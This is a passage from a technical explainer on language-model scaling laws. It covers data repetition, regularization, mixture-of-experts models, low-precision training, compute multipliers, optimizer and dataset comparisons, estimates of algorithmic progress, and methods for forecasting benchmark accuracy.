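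All these copies came from a single run, so they also differed in the learning rate at which pretraining stopped. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and eventually the added damage outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

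How much this matters for larger models is unknown. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in the smaller model began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it. A developer can check for a decline by fine-tuning copies saved at different points in a long run and comparing the results, instead of judging the run by its pretraining loss alone.

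### Repeating scarce text

A team that runs out of new text can train on the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the data gave almost the same loss as training on new text.

Their law keeps the Chinchilla equation but replaces D with a smaller, effective amount of data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the effective amount is:

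U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The fitted constant R* is about 15, so four passes over 100 billion tokens count as about 372 billion new tokens. Additional passes over the same tokens can never raise that total above 1.6 trillion.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models overfit, meaning that they fit their training text ever more closely while their loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens in full and add a penalty for overfitting:

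L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. A version of the law with more constants, in which each extra pass does more damage than the last, fitted their runs better. They tested it by training the model that each law predicted to be best. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

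| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law also gave the best model at the other two budgets Lovelace and colleagues tried. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, a smaller model trained for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that the earlier team had fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of its own. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the earlier team's single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

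Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly, by training matching models on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. Compared with the same amount of new text, repetition raised the loss by about:

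0.02 × (R × N/U)^1.07

Four passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter raise the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. This fits the 2023 finding.

The formula also explains why studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong found that when unique text was held at one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four for web text. A team can therefore apply the best number of passes for a small model to a larger one only if the larger model gets proportionally more unique text.

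Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole collection before starting again. Computer code tolerated less repetition than books.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a more general equation with separate terms for limited size, short training and overfitting. Its predicted loss can't exceed that of a model that guesses at random. They tested it on nine collections of runs, including five from published language-model studies, by holding back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their equation had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. It predicts the best loss reached at any point in a run, so it suits a team that stops training when overfitting begins. If text costs money, the team can use the equation to decide whether to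 spend the next dollar on new text or on another pass over the text it has.

The evidence for these laws comes from small models. Lovelace and colleagues fitted theirs to models of up to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes over the data, and Chai and Xiong used models of up to 2 billion parameters.

### Regularization and ensembles

The limits on repetition also depend on the training method. Weight decay reduces overfitting, but Chai and Xiong used none. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The increase made single-pass training slightly worse at every compute budget, so it is worthwhile only when a team has a lot of compute relative to its data. With 250 million unique tokens, the higher setting gave better results above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, the best model with a weight decay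 of 1.0 had a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best model with 0.1.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when text is limited but compute is not. They trained on only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes. When they increased weight decay, to about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, loss again fell steadily as models got larger. They extended the curve and estimated that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

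Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They extrapolate that larger ensembles of larger models would match the best ordinary training with 5.17 times less text.

An ensemble takes more compute to run, since every model in it has to process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. The evidence for the 5.17-fold saving is weaker, because the figure comes from comparing estimated limits for infinitely large models, using curves fitted to models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pretraining runs like Llama 3's also use tens of thousands of times as much text as the main experiments. The method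 may be more immediately useful in specialized subjects. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method trained on 73 billion.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

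In a mixture-of-experts model, N splits into two quantities, the active parameter count and the total parameter count. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter in training and about 2 in serving. But all the parameters have to fit in memory, and the inactive ones add to what the model can learn. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 480 per active parameter but only about 15 per parameter in total, so it looks heavily overtrained by its active count and slightly undertrained by its total count. A scaling law for these models needs both counts, or one of them and the ratio between them.

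Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, trained small models with the same number of active experts but different totals, and loss kept falling as the total grew. With 8 total experts for each active one, a model needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as it did with 48. Moonshot AI chose the ratio of 48 for Kimi K2, which has 384 experts and sends each token to 8 of them. It did not go higher because more experts make a model harder to train and serve efficiently.

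Ant Group, which makes the Ling models, measured how much more compute an ordinary model needs to match a mixture-of-experts model. It trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that the mixture-of-experts advantage grows as a power law as the share of active parameters shrinks and as the compute budget rises. As a check, it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. They performed about equally well, although the mixture-of-experts model used a seventh of the compute. Kimi K2's training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 600 times as much as the mixture-of-experts model in that test.

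Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues published an earlier law in 2024, in which the advantage over ordinary models also widens with scale. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the law was fitted to runs with 7.57 to 488 tokens per parameter, but the models it predicted would be best had 0.12 to 0.68, well outside that range.

Finished models are weaker evidence than controlled runs, because developers change many things at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a base model with at most 16 billion active parameters performs about as well as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. But DeepSeek had also substantially improved its training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the network's design.

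### Storing numbers in fewer bits

For years, laboratories trained language models mainly with 16-bit numbers. Numbers with 8 or 4 bits take less memory, and chips that support them process them faster, but they store each value less precisely. A team can therefore choose between a smaller model with more precise weights and a larger one with less precise weights.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a law for this choice in 2024. They treat lower precision as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters stored in P bits behaves like a full-precision model with this many:

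N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ comes from the fit. Each further bit recovers less, while the compute needed for arithmetic rises roughly in proportion to P, so an intermediate precision is best. Kumar and colleagues estimated the best precision at about 7 or 8 bits. They fitted their law to 465 runs and tested it on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, far short of a large modern run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* lists a 2025 law that puts the best precision between 4 and 8 bits.

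Developers already use low precision in much larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts in 4 bits and most other weights in 8. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on eight processors with about 64 gibibytes of memory each. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take 529 gibibytes, more than the 512 available.

Precision also affects how far a team should overtrain. Developers often train a model at high precision and round its weights afterwards to make it cheaper to serve. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more harm the more text a model has trained on, and that eventually extra pretraining makes the rounded model worse. Springer and colleagues' experiments with random noise are consistent with this, since rounding also shifts every weight slightly. The table of lifetime savings above does not account for this effect, so a team that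 plans to serve a small, overtrained model in 4 bits should round the models in its ladder the same way before measuring their loss.

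## Choosing data and training methods from small-scale tests

Scaling curves also help a laboratory decide which data and methods to use. Trying every new optimizer, web-page filter or network design at full size would take too much compute, so the laboratory tests them on small models and expresses the difference as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. But multipliers change with scale, sometimes enough to reverse the decision.

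### Reading a multiplier from two curves

The laboratory trains the old and new methods at several compute budgets, tunes each separately, and fits a curve to each set of losses. It then picks a point on the new method's curve and finds the compute at which the old method's curve reaches the same loss. The ratio of the two budgets is the multiplier. If the curves are E + a/C^α for the old method and E + b/C^β for the new one, the multiplier at compute C is:

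M(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

When the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. When the new method has the smaller exponent, its advantage shrinks as compute grows and eventually becomes a disadvantage. The table shows an invented example in which both methods have a loss floor of 1.8. At 10^18 FLOP, the old method has a reducible loss of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.150, while the new method has a reducible loss of 0.9 and an exponent of 0.135.

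| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.800 | 2.700 | 2.0 |
| 10^19 | 2.508 | 2.460 | 1.6 |
| 10^20 | 2.301 | 2.283 | 1.3 |
| 10^21 | 2.155 | 2.154 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 2.051 | 2.060 | 0.8 |
| 10^24 | 1.926 | 1.939 | 0.5 |

On logarithmic axes, the reducible losses form two straight lines that cross just above 10^21 FLOP. A team that stopped testing at 10^20 FLOP would find the new method better in every test. If it then used that method for a run of 10^24 FLOP, it would get a model that the old method could have matched with half the compute. The multiplier falls by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, so the team could anticipate the reversal by extending that trend to its target.

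The gap in loss between the old and new methods is a poorer guide than the compute multiplier, because it narrows as the loss approaches its floor even when the multiplier stays the same. With the old method, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes 7% more compute at 10^18 FLOP and 74% more at 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether better optimizers keep their advantage

Researchers who propose new optimizers often report that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. They traced many of the large speedups to badly tuned baselines. In a training recipe that several earlier studies had borrowed from GPT-3, correcting AdamW's learning rate alone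 doubled its training speed on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for a rival called Lion.

To measure each speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss against training tokens at each model size, then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, adjust each matrix of weights as a whole instead of scaling the update to each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores. The models trained on the most text had average scores of 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would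 do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times the compute-optimal amount, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, did better at eight times. The optimizers' loss curves sometimes crossed during training as the learning rate fell, so a team that compares optimizers halfway through may choose the wrong one.

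*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the shrinking advantage, reporting that Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The experiments used µP and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. The decline that Wen and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from their settings, which they predicted for their largest models from smaller ones. A full sweep for AdamW showed that its predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the predictions were less accurate for Muon, its advantage would have seemed to shrink.

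Neither set of experiments went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so the forecast for 7 billion is uncertain. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. This is good evidence that Muon works at that scale, but not that it beats AdamW there.

### Ranking datasets with one small model

Comparing datasets by loss is hard because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on simple children's stories will have a low loss on more of the same stories, even if it has learned little else. Teams therefore train a model on each dataset and test all the models on the same outside text or benchmarks.

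In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well results from small models predict which dataset is best for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 text datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. They ranked the datasets by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked for each pair whether the dataset that scored higher with small models also scored higher at a billion parameters.

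Rankings of data collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would do better in the larger models for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used roughly 2% as much compute as a larger one. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Many of those pairs probably involved collections of similar quality, where a mistake matters little. For some collections, scores at a billion parameters varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

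Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve for each dataset, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size, even though such a ranking can't detect curves that cross later. The trends they observed often crossed, but they found it hard to separate real crossings from noise in the scores. The high accuracy of the simple ranking suggests that real reversals were fairly uncommon over this range. However, the largest models used only about 50 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones. Rankings have much more opportunity to reverse when a laboratory plans a run thousands of times larger than its tests.

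The accuracy of the ranking also depends on the benchmark. Small models could rank datasets for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with far less compute than for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to be useful. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that each model gave to the correct solution, accuracy rose from little better than chance to 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

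### Gains from data and gains from training methods

An experiment published in September 2026 measured how much public datasets and public training methods had each improved since 2019. The researchers chose one dataset and one training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest recipe was that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the latest dataset was UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of web pages selected for usefulness by a trained classifier. The researchers compared the models on the ten benchmarks used in *DataDecide*.

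At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in methods as much as using 3.7 times. The researchers measured the combined gain directly at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the two. They found that the contributions of data and methods to the benchmark score mostly added together. The equivalent compute gains therefore need not multiply, so a team should test its final combination instead of multiplying the separate gains.

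The benchmarks are fairly easy and consist mostly of English multiple-choice questions, which affects how the datasets rank. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection, but a programming test might well have reversed that order. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at every budget below 10^19 FLOP but did worse at 10^19, even though it had a lower loss on separate web text. Noise in the benchmark scores may explain that result.

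The largest budget was also about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and data filtering may help less at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. One reason could be that strict filtering leaves so little text that a large run has to repeat it many times. Many improvements in methods keep large runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long inputs, and these benefits barely show in a test at 10^19 FLOP. Both effects suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of the gains in the largest runs than the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 imply. But the experiment also left out synthetic text and text that laboratories buy or commission, so the true share is unknown.

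### Methods that work best at large scale

A method is scale-dependent if its multiplier changes with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods among the major advances of 2012 to 2023. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers without four later improvements, and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

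The two kinds of Transformer had nearly the same exponent, so the four later improvements together acted as a constant multiplier on compute. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gave a multiplier of about 77.

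Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 352 |
| From that rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, which is needed because the gains from each change multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same years might be only about 20-fold, so a university group training tiny models would have seen a small fraction of the progress that a large company did.

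The figure of 352 depends on extending curves from very small models to a budget at which nobody trains LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent and that better tuning might narrow the gap. The figure of 3.7 depends on the assumption that developers followed each rule for dividing their compute. The total also excludes gains from better data and tokenizers.

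It may also understate scale dependence because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to two other estimates, 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP from the scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues and 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP from Ant Group's. The two laws give clearly different sizes for the advantage, but in both it grows with compute.

A laboratory may reject a valuable method because it does badly in a small test. Suppose a method has a multiplier of 0.8 at 10^18 FLOP, and the multiplier grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. It would reach 1 at 10^19 FLOP, matching the existing method, and about 3 at 10^24. A team that tests several sizes can see the rise and keep the method for a larger trial. But larger trials take a lot of compute. A survey of past advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*,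 found that the biggest ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

### Why estimates of yearly progress disagree

Researchers also use multipliers to estimate how fast the field is improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this yearly rate with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using models.

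A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a capability score on a single scale. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k ln F + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Models in the same family share a recipe, so differences in their scores give an estimate of k. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and raising *e* to the result gives a gain in compute efficiency of about sixfold a year.

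The estimate is very sensitive to the slope k. Using the slope from only the first Llama generation gives a fivefold gain a year, while the Llama 2 slope gives fourfold and the Llama 3.1 slope gives twentyfold. With a lower slope, compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to methods and data. Each slope is based on only four models, and once statistical error is included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

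The calculation also assumes that new methods raise b and leave k alone. If a new recipe has a steeper slope k′ and a different constant b′, the compute multiplier becomes:

M(F) = e^((b′ − b)/k) × F^((k′ − k)/k)

The second factor grows with compute. If the slope rises by 10%, a year of research that yields a threefold gain at 10^21 FLOP yields a 7.5-fold gain at 10^25. Ho and colleagues recognize this problem but lacked enough data to measure how k changes, so their sixfold figure does not apply to any particular amount of compute.

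The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models that keep the same design but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, if the gain over Transformers is assumed to be a constant twofold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, and that much of the measured gain may come from using a few scale-dependent methods with more compute.

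This affects a debate about whether AI systems that automate AI research could make rapid progress without more computing power. If most past gains appeared only because compute kept growing, they poorly predict what would happen with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress often. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company can train a model using the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

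The distortion depends on how much compute grows between measurements. If a method's multiplier grows as C^0.1, tripling the compute raises it by only 12%, and a thousandfold increase doubles it. Each new measurement also compares the latest methods with the previous ones. Both include the older discoveries, so the growing benefit of those discoveries mostly cancels out. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check. Estimates that use a single starting point from a decade ago are much more exposed to the distortion, because compute budgets have grown by many orders of magnitude since.

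## Predicting benchmark scores

A laboratory can't tell from a forecast of loss how many questions a model will answer correctly, and accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, the smallest models guess and score about 25%, larger ones improve quickly, and the best level off near 100%. If every model in a ladder is still guessing, accuracy stays flat across the ladder, and the laboratory can't use it to predict the later rise.

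### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual solution is to predict accuracy in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, describe a version from the Allen Institute for AI. They first measure each small model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. This task loss falls as a model gives the right answers more probability, even while it is still choosing wrong ones. They fit the Chinchilla equation to the task losses and extend it to the planned model. They then plot accuracy against task loss and fit an S-shaped curve:

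accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and k sets how steep the curve is. Putting the forecast loss into this equation gives the forecast accuracy.

The table shows an invented benchmark with four options, an L₀ of 0.80 and a k of 20. In every row, the model's actual loss is 0.02 lower than forecast.

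| Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 25.2% | 25.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 33.9% | 37.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| 0.70 | 91.1% | 93.8% | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The same error in loss changes accuracy by more than 7 points in the middle of the curve but hardly at all at either end, so an accurate forecast near 25% or 100% is weak evidence that the method works. Real curves can be less steep than this one. In Bhagia and colleagues' fits, an error of 0.02 at the steepest point would change accuracy by 4.6 points on HellaSwag and 1.8 points on MMLU.

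### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a benchmark that asks models to write short Python functions. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly to the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

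Because the law averages the logarithms of success rates, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. The law can therefore reflect progress on problems that small models nearly always fail. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI had to restrict the law to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These results are strong evidence because the predictions were registered in advance, but the predictions were for the average log pass rate within each group, not GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of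 67%.

Meta used the two-step method to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it fitted a line relating task loss to compute, using the small runs from which it had chosen the model's size, and extended the line 3,800-fold in compute. For the S-curve, it added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. These models probably covered the upper part of the curve, which the small ones had not reached. The forecast slightly underestimated the final accuracy, but errors in predicted loss have little effect on predicted accuracy near the top of this benchmark. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 94.8% and the 405-billion-parameter model 96.9%.

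Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over many benchmarks, and included models trained well past the compute-optimal amount of text. Their 104 models had 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and up to 640 training tokens for each. Using a three-hundredth of the compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. They then related the average error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, to the loss L:

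error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

A forecast from runs that used a twentieth of the compute came within 0.05% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 benchmarks. The forecast for the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model came within 3.6%. The first result was partly luck. When the larger model was trained on two other datasets, the forecasts were off by 0.14% and 2.94%, and leaving the largest small run out of the original fit raised the forecast's error from 0.05% to 10.64%. Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse, off by 2% to 82%. The average is easier to predict because forecasts that are too high and too low partly cancel.

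Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual benchmarks. They trained 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used these to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

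| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7B model, in points | Error for the 13B model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts for the top four benchmarks were within about 2 points, although the target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The ladder also predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge, the benchmark that Meta predicted well, where the ladder overestimated the task loss by 7% and 9%. A laboratory with a smaller ladder or different data may therefore be unable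 to predict a benchmark that another laboratory can.

### Predicting accuracy directly

The two-step method needs a correct answer whose probability can stand in for accuracy. This is awkward for programming and mathematics, where many different texts can be correct. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to compute at Apple:

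−log Q = A/C^α

Multiple-choice scores were first rescaled so that guessing counted as zero. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of accuracy, successive increases would take accuracy from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. This S-shaped curve requires only two constants.

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the law on runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit it. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error on HumanEval was 1.7 points. They argue that predicting scores directly is more accurate than the two-step method because the errors of the two steps compound.

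Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one equation, average errors exceeded 30 points. But that equation had seven constants fitted to 16 runs, and the runs varied widely in tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues kept that ratio at 20 for their simple law. Their version for varying ratios had four constants and an average error of 1.8 points. Direct prediction therefore works when there are many runs and the equation is simple, but this test extrapolated much less far than the Allen Institute's forecasts, which extrapolated by factors of 80 and 200.

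### Benchmarks that do not follow a simple curve

Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 benchmarks from a list of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat guessing by 10 points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 benchmarks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

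The 39% figure would probably differ for larger models. The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so scores on harder benchmarks such as MMLU stayed close to chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted abrupt S-shaped improvement as irregular, although the two-step method can sometimes fit it. Still, the benchmarks were well known, and a laboratory that assumed all 46 would follow a simple curve would have been wrong about most of them.

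Small changes in setup could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama seemed better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, when they plotted scores against loss on held-out C4 text. When they plotted the same models' CoQA scores against loss on computer code, C4 seemed better. Training on a dataset with more code lowers loss on code but does not necessarily help with conversation, so models with equal loss on code can differ in other abilities.

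How a benchmark is run also matters. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*, the study of 25 datasets. The two studies used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices.

A single laboratory can avoid some of these problems by keeping its data and tests fixed. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes, designs or tokenizers differ. They add that benchmark forecasts are less reliable than forecasts of pretraining loss because they are affected by tuning problems from every training stage.

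### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice accuracy can be erratic even when the loss on correct answers falls smoothly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The loss on that answer is the same however the model divides the remaining 0.6, but the model answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2 and incorrectly if one of them gets all 0.6.

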